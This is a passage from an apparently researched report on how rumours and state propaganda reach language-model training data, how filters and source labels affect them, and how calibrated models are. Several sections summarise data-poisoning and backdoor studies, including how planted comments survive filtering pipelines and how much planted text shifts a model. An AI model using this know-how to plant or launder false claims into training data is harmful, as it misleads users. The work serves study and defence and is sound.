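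When a model summarises a source, it can leave out who made a claim. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the US legal fight over banning TikTok, then asked questions ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. Of 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination, meaning a statement the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents.

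The models rarely invented names or numbers, but some answers presented one person's view as a general fact. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Other answers used hedges such as "is seen as" without identifying who held the view. If a model dropped the attribution from news about Iran, "Iranian media reported that she had died" could become "she died", even if every retrieved page had attributed the claim properly.

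The 30% figure includes all kinds of hallucination, so it is not the rate at which attributions disappeared. One person judged all the answers, and Hagar and colleagues describe their findings as directional. NotebookLM's lower rate suggests that requiring citations may help, but the three products differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

### Confidence about questions with no answer yet

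Few studies of public models collect probabilities and score them later. Nel (2025) did so in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. Nel tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions that closed in October and November 2025, after all the models' training data had ended. Each model was instructed to reason about the question, answer yes or no, give a probability for "yes", and be calibrated.

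The questions are forecasts, mostly about sport, politics and entertainment, rather than rumours. They show whether a model tends to be overconfident when it can't have learned the answer, but not whether viral text caused the overconfidence. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
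| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were more confident than accurate. They were also not much more accurate than answering "no" to every question, which would have been right 60% of the time. With 300 questions, chance alone could shift a model's accuracy by about three points in either direction, so Claude's small gap between confidence and accuracy could be partly luck. The gaps for GPT-5.2 and Qwen are too large to be explained by chance.

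Nel also reports expected calibration errors between 0.120 for Claude and 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that extended reasoning worsened calibration. Those figures are less reliable than the averages in the table. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but put the probability of "yes" below 50% only once. It apparently reported its confidence in its own answer, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Claude answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 probabilities below 50%, so it seems to have followed the instructions much more closely. That could explain much of its lead. The averages in the table avoid the problem because they count a 5% chance of "yes" as 95% confidence in "no".

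Karkar and Chopra's confidence scores seem to have the same fault. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions without news, but its Brier score was 0.40. If it had always given its chosen answer a probability of at least 50%, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

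## How much viral text reaches training data, and what does filtering remove?

Some viral text reaches training data, but outsiders can't tell how much. SpacexAI and Meta say they train on posts from their own social networks, and other developers use web crawls that pick up comments and copied posts. Filters remove most of the crawled pages, mainly because of their language, layout or style. An unconfirmed claim in good prose has none of the features these filters are designed to detect.

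### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers filling in the official template should list the top 10% of all the domains they scraped. By August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none named the websites the developer had crawled. Most also omitted which version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the developer had used. Each version covers a particular period, so without this detail nobody can check whether a model's data stopped before or after a claim was corrected. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries, and 46 models for which the lab could find none.

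SpacexAI, formerly xAI, is the most open about training on social media. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists posts on X as pretraining text, except those from users who opted out, and includes X among the sites that may supply the largest share of crawled content. X has also agreed not to train Grok on EU users' public posts, according to Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts*.

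Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark lists public Facebook and Instagram posts as training data. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) says that Meta planned to use adults' public posts, comments and captions, including old ones. If Meta does the same outside Europe, adults' public posts from January 2020 about arson in the Australian bushfires would be eligible for training.

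Other developers do not name any social network. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) identifies only one dataset, Common Crawl, and says the most relevant crawled sites include "community and general-interest sites", which could mean forums. Google's *Gemma 4* describes its crawled sites as educational, government, legal and research sites. Anthropic describes only one individual dataset, Common Crawl, according to AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*.

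Developers can also buy social media text. Rallies' *Google pays Reddit $60M yearly for AI data, YouTube auto-labels AI videos*, a second-hand source, reports that Google agreed in early 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for training content. Reddit later sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had scraped users' comments without permission to train Claude, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the complaint, *Reddit sues Anthropic over alleged unauthorized use of user data* (2025).

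None of this shows how much viral text reaches training data. SpacexAI, Meta and OpenAI each report "more than 10 trillion" tokens of text, the top band on the EU disclosure form. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that this band has no upper limit and also contains an open model with only three billion parameters. The three companies do not say how many posts they used or how they treated reposts, so an estimate of how often a particular rumour appeared in the training data for Grok or Muse Spark would be guesswork.

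### What open datasets show

Researchers can search open datasets directly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies all of FineWeb, a widely used open dataset, and 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the dataset behind the open OLMo 3 models. Rumours probably enter such datasets more through comment sections, articles that quote posts, and sites that copy other sites than through the original posts.

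*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state media articles that had survived filtering in FineWeb and its multilingual version. These came from outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence, from the BBC to Russia's RT. State media differs from rumour and much of it is accurate, but governments often use it to publish their own versions of disputed events.

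These articles made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, compared with 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. A model's answers depend on how often a claim appears relative to competing claims, so a government's version of an event could dominate in a language with little other text.

FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so many of the 118 million articles are repeats. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million. A false report that stays online for a year can therefore enter the dataset several times, even if nobody reposts it. A correction can also enter several times, but it will have appeared in fewer crawls because it came later.

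The share of English state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues applied 2025 ratings to every year, but ratings from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. They attribute the sharp increase since 2024 mainly to independent outlets blocking crawlers.

News sites in general show the same pattern. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined robots.txt files, which websites use to tell crawlers what they may collect. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Crawlers can ignore these files, but OpenAI says it respects them and also applies them to public datasets where it can.

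Blocking could make the training text about a rumour more one-sided. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, 110 of 200 news articles and 790 of 800 social media posts assert the rumour. If blocking removes a random half of the news articles, the share of documents asserting it rises from 90% to 94%, and the share hedging or correcting it falls from 10% to 6%. Licensing deals with publishers may restore some of the missing articles.

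### A filtering pipeline, step by step

Graf and colleagues measured how much text from comment sections would survive the filters used for Dolma 3. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, replaced existing comments with test text in archived copies rather than on live websites, and ran the copies through the filters.

| Step | Share surviving the step | Pages left from 100,000 crawled |
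|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes blocklists and simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The last three steps together kept 5.5% of the pages that reached them. A comment on a randomly chosen page would have had about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data (0.15% in the paper's introduction). Most of the loss comes from the first step, because few pages have comments. A comment already on a crawled page has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data.

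**Blocklists** remove pages by web address. They can exclude a known hoax site if somebody has listed it, but they can't detect claims within a page. The only outside blocklist that OpenAI and SpacexAI mention in their summaries covers piracy and counterfeiting.

**Text extraction** turns a web page into plain text and discards menus and other clutter. It also drops some comments because of their position on the page, regardless of their content.

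Simple filtering rules check features such as document length, word length, repetition and the ratio of symbols to words. They might remove a page that contains only a short post making a claim with many hashtags, but a full-length article making the same claim would pass.

**Language filters** keep text that a small classifier labels as English and that contains some common English words. They don't test whether text is accurate, but they can remove a correction while keeping the original claim. If an Iranian outlet published a denial only in Persian, an English dataset would contain it only if someone had reported it in English.

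**Deduplication** comes closest to addressing virality because it removes repeated text, but it removes copied corrections as well as copied rumours. In Graf and colleagues' test, it had no effect on whether comments survived filtering, because a comment is only part of a page and two different articles with the same comment don't count as duplicates.

**Quality classifiers** score each document, often by its resemblance to text such as Wikipedia articles or educational material. A well-written false claim can easily pass. In one test by Graf and colleagues, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter, with a quality score about 300 times the minimum. A classifier that gives higher scores to encyclopedic writing might score a flat assertion higher than a hedged report, though Graf and colleagues did not test this.

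A count from another dataset suggests that propaganda can get high quality scores. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset for domains linked to Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, and found 30 matching documents per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. This is weak evidence, because he judged only 2.68% of the matches in the wider web archive to be hardcore propaganda. Two thirds of those matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have long-established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so the search may have counted ordinary journalism.

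The filters reject most pages of this kind, whatever their comments contain. Pages with bad comments survived 5.5% of the time, only slightly less often than pages with their original comments (7.2%). The 5.5% survival rate therefore doesn't mean that the filters catch 94.5% of bad comments.

If a filter removes assertions, hedges and corrections at the same rate, the model sees less text about the rumour, but the balance does not change. Keeping 5.5% of 900 assertions, 60 hedges and 40 corrections leaves about 50, 3 and 2, so about 90% of the documents still assert the claim. The balance improves if the filter keeps a larger share of the kind of text that contains more doubt. Suppose it keeps 30% of the news articles in the earlier example but only 5% of the social media posts. About 73% of the remaining documents then assert the rumour. These two rates are invented, and it would be useful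 to measure the real ones for rumours and their corrections.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test this step, Graf and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. The rewriting destroyed nearly all the artificial test strings, such as random characters, but claims that one company was better than another remained in 65.3% of documents.

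When a model rewrites a rumour, the wording it keeps matters as much as the claim. The model could drop attributions, as the chatbots in Hagar and colleagues' test sometimes did, but Graf and colleagues checked only whether each claim remained. Meta lists summarisation as a curation method but does not explain how it uses it.

### Whether the surviving text changes a model

Graf and colleagues then added short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to Dolma 3 web text and pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the mixture. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A neutral model should score about 50%.

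The table shows the increase over a model of the same size that had not seen the passages, in percentage points.

| Share of training tokens | 65M model, after pretraining | 65M model, after post-training | 1.3B model, after pretraining | 1.3B model, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

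Post-training on ordinary chat and safety examples, which never mentioned the promoted claims, removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. At the two lower doses, about a fifth remained in the largest model. The remaining differences of two or three points could easily be chance, because each score comes from only 20 test items per pair of companies. The effect disappeared in the largest model when the passages were plain text without question-and-answer labels.

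This result is more encouraging than that of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who found that the effects of three of four kinds of planted text lasted through post-training. But both studies used planted text, and a preference between companies is not a claim about an event. The score also compares probabilities, and Tian and Rizoiu found that a model can assert a falsehood even when it gives the truth a higher probability.

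It is hard to say which row of the table best represents a rumour. If 10,000 posts of 50 tokens each survive filtering, they contain 500,000 tokens in total. The English part of FineWeb has about 15 trillion tokens, so the lowest dose in the table would be 150 million tokens, 300 times as many as in the posts. A story that led the news for weeks might come closer to that dose, since 100,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each contain 100 million tokens.

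If the number of copies matters more than their share of the training data, the hypothetical rumour is nearly the same size as the lowest dose given to the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was about 520,000 tokens out of about 52 billion. At the lowest dose, the effect before post-training grew with model size, from 3.0 to 11.2 points. Larger models also trained on more text, and therefore on more copies at the same share, so the experiment can't show whether size or the number of copies caused the increase.

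In 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 documents could compromise a model whatever its size. This well-known result doesn't settle the question for viral rumours because, as Graf and colleagues describe it, the work concerned backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour when they appear in a prompt. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so little in the training data counteracts what the model learns about it. With a rumour, the training data can also include corrections, hedged reports and everything else written about the event.

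### Russian and Chinese propaganda in a large model

*Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published in April 2026, found 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single Common Crawl release contains about two billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up about 0.002% of it. DFRLab concludes that the pages will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is possible on narrow topics with little other coverage, but the page count alone doesn't establish it.

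Most of the Pravda pages were too recent to test, because the training data for the model DFRLab used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, ended in December 2023. DFRLab therefore tried older material. Given the opening sentence of a January 2023 RT article about alleged American biolabs in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced most of a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster.

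The same method failed with Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages do not always reach a model. Meta may well have filtered the site out, but the test can't confirm that, because models can learn from a page without being able to reproduce it. For some Chinese sites, the crawler had saved only empty pages, because the text loaded only after a browser ran a script.

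A model that recites an article wouldn't necessarily state its claims as fact. DFRLab supplied the opening sentence to a base model, which only continues text. A post-trained version might reject the biolabs claim when a user asks about it. The recitation does show that an article making a false claim, or copies of it, got through Meta's filters.

Commercial chatbots seem to have memorised similar material. Waight and colleagues gave several of them the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases correctly, which was at least as high as their rate for general web text. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete such phrases substantially more often.

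DFRLab argues that only full retraining can remove harmful content from a model. That is probably too strong, since Tian and Rizoiu restored most correct answers about capital cities by further training on true statements, though sometimes with side effects. Filtering out harmful content before training would still avoid the need for repairs.

### Tests of filtered training data

Testing whether a filter helps requires comparing otherwise matched models trained with and without it. Graf and colleagues propose several filters but do not test any of them. Their proposals include treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and flagging comments that appear between one crawl and the next.

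*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares filters, though for post-training rather than pretraining. The researchers start with documents about particular subjects, some written by people and some by a model. They use different filters to remove claims classified as incorrect, train models on what remains, and measure how often each model hallucinates. According to the paper's subtitle, "Models' Internal Beliefs Can Improve Factuality". Such beliefs are unlikely to help with an unfolding event, because a model can't have learned much about it yet.

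The bushfire experiment gives an idea of what a perfect filter might achieve. When neutral text replaced the misleading posts in training, the small model made the arrest claim in 3% of answers instead of 42%. No real filter could identify the misleading passages so precisely, especially while a claim was still unresolved.

### What stricter filters would cost

Developers could filter by outlet reputation. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to classify 3,369 news sites as reputable and 710 as sources of misinformation. But *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which uses the same ratings, describes them as "contested and Anglophone-centric". The ratings also apply to outlets rather than individual claims, so filtering by them would not have removed the *Telegraph*'s false story about a Chinese cargo plane.

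An outlet's rating can change for reasons that have little to do with its old articles. In 2025 the database that Li and colleagues used reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to state-controlled. A filter that excluded state-controlled outlets would have kept about nine million of the agency's English pages under the old rating and removed them all under the new one, including articles from 2013. It would also remove about a tenth of all Uyghur text.

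In the Iranian case, excluding state and semi-official media would have removed the original false reports that Khamenei's wife had died, but not the foreign articles that repeated them. It would also have removed Iran's confirmation of Khamenei's death and Fars's later denial that his wife had died.

Filtering by source can remove a large share of training text. Excluding text from publishers that had opted out cut one set of Google training data from 160 billion tokens to 80 billion, according to a court document described in Pixel Envy's *Publisher Opt-Outs Affected Half of Google’s A.I. Training*.

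Filtering by engagement would remove the most shared posts. Xing and colleagues found that training on short, popular posts harmed reasoning, which is a reason to use fewer of them, true or not. But popularity is a crude filter for rumours. Most of the resolved rumours in Zubiaga and colleagues' data were true, so removing widely shared posts would remove more true reports than false ones. It would also remove eyewitness accounts, such as the videos of street celebrations after Khamenei's death, which are sometimes the best early evidence. Copied articles usually carry no record of how often they were shared, so only companies with their own platforms, such as Meta and SpacexAI, could apply this filter widely.

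Claim matching compares each document with a database of claims that fact-checkers have examined. It is more precise than a rating, but it misses rumours that nobody has checked. It also has to distinguish documents that make a claim from those that deny it, because corrections usually repeat what they correct. A filter that deleted every match would also remove the corrections, so the model would have nothing to counter the rumour with if a user later mentioned it.

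A waiting period seems the most promising of these options for unresolved claims, because it doesn't require anyone to judge them early. The developer holds back text about recent events for, say, a month, and then collects the later coverage too. A month is far longer than the median false rumour took to resolve in Zubiaga and colleagues' data, and Fars also took less than a month to deny the death of Khamenei's wife. Corrections accumulate during the wait, and the developer can use them to find the false reports, which remain in the data until the developer removes or labels them. About a third of the rumours in Zubiaga and colleagues' data never resolved, and waiting would do little for those.

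Delaying the use of news text in training makes a model's knowledge older at release. OpenAI collected some of GPT-6 Astra's training data as late as 6 August 2026 and released the model in the EU on 3 September. With a month's delay, its newest news text would have been nearly two months old at release instead of one. A chatbot can fill that gap with web search, but its search results would then include the newest rumours, which a filter on training data can't remove.

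## Can a model learn to discount a claim by its source?

A developer could keep doubtful text and tell the model where it came from, instead of deleting it. In small experiments, models have learned to absorb less from a source that had proved unreliable, and to follow credibility labels on retrieved pages. Without such training, they seem much better at distinguishing a ministry from an anonymous user than a reliable news outlet from an unreliable one. No study seems to have tested any of these methods on unresolved rumours.

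### Ministries, newspapers and strangers

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on pairs of tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the versions. Because the facts were invented and both versions were plausible, the models couldn't use prior knowledge or common sense to choose.

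The researchers asked each question without sources, then again with an invented source attached to each table. They measured

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

where P(A) is the model's probability for version A, scaled so that A and B add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives version A 55% without sources, and 70% once a government agency is the source for A and a social media user is the source for B. Its preference for the agency is 15 points. The researchers averaged this over 7,440 pairs, showing each pair in both orders because models also tend to favour an answer for its position.

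All 13 models preferred a version with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Higher newspaper circulation and more followers also increased a source's influence. However, Zubiaga and colleagues' data showed that follower counts are a poor guide to unresolved rumours.

Repetition could reverse the models' ranking of sources. When two social media users each had their own copy of the same table, all the models favoured the users' version over the government's, and the average preference moved by 34 points. It still moved by 30 points when both copies came from the same user, but by only 6 when a single table named both users as its sources. The models therefore responded far more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

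Bayes' rule gives nearly the opposite pattern. Suppose the two versions are equally likely at first, the agency is right 80% of the time, and each user is right 60% of the time. The agency's report gives odds of 4 to 1 for its version. One user's post gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for the other version, and a second copy of that post adds nothing. Two users who found out independently give odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, and it would take four such users to outweigh the agency.

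The researchers also added the option "Can't be answered". Even when two sources contradicted each other, nine of the 13 models gave this option a probability of about 12% or less. The other four gave it between 40% and 56%.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned one small model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained a copy that saw one table twice to give the same answers as a frozen copy that saw each table once. They used newspapers and private individuals as sources in training, and government agencies and social media users in testing.

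Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when the claim competing with the government's had no source, and by 78.3% when it came from a social media user. In the first case, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. In the second, that preference rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points, so the method can change the model's source preferences as well as reduce the effect of repetition.

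The training makes a model's treatment of sources more consistent, but it doesn't make the ranking correct. A model that had learned to favour government sources would still favour them when a government was lying. Schuster and colleagues also note that removing duplicates would have worked just as well in their simple setting. Real search results are harder to deduplicate, and they don't know whether their method would work on them.

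### Good and bad news outlets

The results look much worse when all the sources are news sites. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers in a given year. They then told the model that a real news site had given a particular answer and asked for its own answer again. The answer attributed to the site was the true number multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers measured with a composite of several outlet ratings.

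A model that made good use of a claim's source would change its answer more when the claim came from a reliable site. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The overall correlation was 0.03, and no model scored above 0.06. The overall correlation with the site's popularity was 0.07.

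The mixture of questions could partly explain these low correlations, since some answers leave more room for change than others. To control for this, the researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier. The more reliable site produced the larger change in only 51–52% of those pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

These results don't contradict Schuster and colleagues', because the two experiments asked different things of the models:

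| | Schuster and colleagues | Ashkinaze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Invented, of four different types | Real news sites of varying reliability |
| Claims shown | Two that contradict each other | One, after the model has given its own answer |
| Can the model know the answer? | No | Often |
| Measure | Shift in the probability of one version | Size of the change in a number |

A model can tell a ministry from a username by name alone, but it needs information about two newspapers to tell which is careful and which is careless.

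The second design also reduces the penalty for ignoring the source. Four in five claims were false regardless of the site they were attributed to, so a reputable newspaper was as likely as an unreliable site to supply a number three times too high. A model that judged only whether a number was plausible could behave sensibly and still score close to zero. The low scores show that the models made little use of outlet reliability, but not how much accuracy they would lose as a result when using real search results.

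When asked to rate each site first, the models did so moderately well, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the composite. They only partly used those ratings, with a correlation of 0.46 between a model's own rating and the size of the change. Asking for a rating first raised the correlation between the size of the change and actual reliability to 0.089, which is still low.

Schuster and colleagues also found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model favoured one type of source when answering questions but named the opposite type when asked directly which was more credible. A developer who tests a model only by asking it to rate outlets could therefore misjudge how it will use them.

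All these models are now old. Schuster and colleagues tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models in the news-site study ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that improved their answers, but no better at taking the source's reliability into account. GPT-5 scored 0.22 on the first measure, the highest of any model, and 0.032 on the second. These results don't show whether later models have solved the problem.

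### When the prompt includes a track record

Models do better when they are shown how often a source has been right. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B. The prompt described two villagers who had each made 20 weekly forecasts of whether a river would rise. One had been right 18 times and the other 10.

The models gave a new river forecast 15 to 41 points more credence when the better forecaster endorsed it. If both outcomes are equally common, the forecasters' raw records (90% and 50% correct) would justify a difference of about 40 points. Qwen (41 points) and Sonnet (38) came close, but Llama-3.3-70B (15) and GPT-5 (19) fell well short.

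Five of the six models also used the record to judge claims about natural causes of other village events, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever. On these claims, the better forecaster's endorsement counted for 18 to 30 points more than the other's. For claims about spirits, the difference was at most 6 points. Limiting trust to related subjects seems reasonable, since someone who predicts rivers well may know little about spirits. Similarly, a newspaper with a good record on elections could be a weak source on a distant war.

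Real outlets rarely come with a record of which of their unconfirmed reports proved true. Ordinary outlet ratings don't include this information, so someone would have to track the reports and record the outcomes.

### Learning which source to trust during training

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that developers normally pretrain models on text without information about its source. Anything models learn about telling sources apart comes mainly from style. A model could therefore treat a rumour written in the style of a news article the same way it treats a real article.

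Two early experiments tested what happens when training text names its sources. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used 60 invented chatbots and two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included an unattributed description that agreed with one of the two sources. The researchers varied how often it agreed with TechNews, then asked GPT-3 about the other 20 chatbots.

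The model gave TechNews's version in 98% of answers when TechNews had been right every time, 100% when it had been right 90% of the time, 92% when it had been right 75% of the time, and 60% when the two sources were equally reliable. The model had learned from the first 40 chatbots which source to follow for the rest.

Following the better source is sensible, but it doesn't make a model calibrated. Suppose TechNews is also right about 75% of the remaining chatbots. A model that follows it in 92% of answers will be right 0.92 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 71% of the time. If it states every answer as fact, 29% of those statements will be wrong.

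Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's record affects how much a model absorbs from its later statements. They used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and proceeded in steps:

1. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and wrote statements linking each alias to a name. Each statement began with one of two random strings, or tags, that stood for two sources.
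2. They trained the model on these statements together with questions and answers about the aliases. Statements with the first tag always fitted the answers (xyz was a queen). Statements with the second tag never did.
3. They trained the same model on statements about new aliases, using both tags but no questions or answers. Nothing at this stage showed which statements were true.
4. They asked questions about the new aliases. The model answered as though a statement were true more often when it carried the reliable tag.

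The third step resembles encountering a new rumour, because the model sees a claim and its source but no evidence that would settle it. The difference between the tags was small but consistent over 20 runs. It grew as the first tag better predicted which statements fitted the answers, and disappeared when the tag carried no information. It also appeared in other model families and was stronger in larger models.

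The researchers aren't sure why this happens. One possibility is that the first round of training changes the model so that learning a statement with the reliable tag also improves its answers to related questions. Their measurements of how the model's parameters would change partly support this. Oddly, on direct questions about who an alias stood for, the model did better after learning statements with a completely new tag than after learning statements with the reliable one. This result counts against a simple explanation based on trust.

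The model doesn't seem to have stored which tag each statement carried. When the model answered questions about an alias, a simple classifier could not recover the tag from the model's internal activity, at least with the usual word order. If rumours work the same way, a model might learn less from an unreliable site, which could lower the assertion rate, without being able to warn users that a claim came from one.

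Also, "reliable" in these experiments means only that a source agreed with the other training text. If a false rumour dominates that text, the sources that repeated it will look more reliable than those that questioned it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings.

Later work has not yet shown that the effect matters in realistic training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that in both experiments the model infers from the answers how reliable each source is, but this reinterprets the same results. Slocum and colleagues came closer to a test when they rewrote the documents they had used to implant false claims. Some versions cited well-known people and institutions, some cited plausible invented ones, and some had no signs of credibility. These changes had little effect on how well models learned the claims.

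That result is discouraging, but it doesn't refute the earlier ones. A source's apparent credibility may matter less to a model than its record of errors. The earlier models had evidence that one source was often wrong, while Slocum and colleagues' models saw documents that all supported the same claim, and nothing in the training gave them a reason to distrust an institution.

### Web addresses and document numbers

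Developers already have a source label for most web text, its address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that puts the site's address before each document, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The researchers calculated the training loss only on the document, so the model used the address without having to predict it. They left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

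A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten general benchmarks after this training, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. The ordinary model needed 50% more text to match that average. On TruthfulQA, one of the ten, the ordinary model scored 35.2% and the model with this training scored 38.5%. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and none of the benchmarks tested rumours, conflicting reports or calibration.

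Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well on average, which suggests that the benefit came from marking which documents belonged together rather than from reputable names. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random tags worked similarly, although their model also had evidence about which group was right.

After training, users could partly control the model's output by starting the prompt with a web address. With no example questions in the prompt, the model scored 60.9% on a common-sense test when given a trivia site's address and 53.6% when given the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board. Starting with Wikipedia's address made its output less toxic. These results don't show that the model learned to doubt unconfirmed reports.

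Researchers disagree about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up pretraining, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores did help if they were fine-grained. A quality score is closer to a credibility label than a web address is, but it typically rates how educational a page is, not whether its claims are true.

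Source-aware training instead aims to let a model cite the document where it learned something. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave each of 100,000 invented documents containing facts about fictional people its own identifier. After further pretraining on these documents, the model learned from examples to answer a question and then give the identifier of the document that supported the answer.

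Putting a document's identifier once at its beginning or end did not teach the model to cite documents outside its examples. Repeating the identifier after every sentence did, but lengthened the training text by about 80%. With that method, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of the correct answers. Putting the identifier once at the end also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

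Khalifa and colleagues did not test whether a model discounts weak sources. Each fact appeared in only one original document, so sources never disagreed, and every fact was true within the invented world. Their method could still help with rumours, because a model that can name the site behind a claim lets the reader judge it. But a model whose citations are wrong half the time could also credit a rumour to a respectable newspaper.

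### Labels on retrieved pages

A label is easier to use when the model reads the page while answering, because the prompt then contains both the label and the claim. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, marked each retrieved document as having high, medium or low credibility. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples whose answers explained how the labels had affected the choice of evidence. They call the method credibility-aware generation.

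For one test, they took 480 questions from news quizzes and had language models write fake articles supporting wrong answers. For another, they used 321 questions whose answers change over time and mixed current articles with outdated or irrelevant ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when 75% of the articles in the first test were fake and when 80% of the documents in the second were unhelpful.

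| Model | Fake news, no labels | Fake news, labels | Outdated pages, no labels | Outdated pages, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
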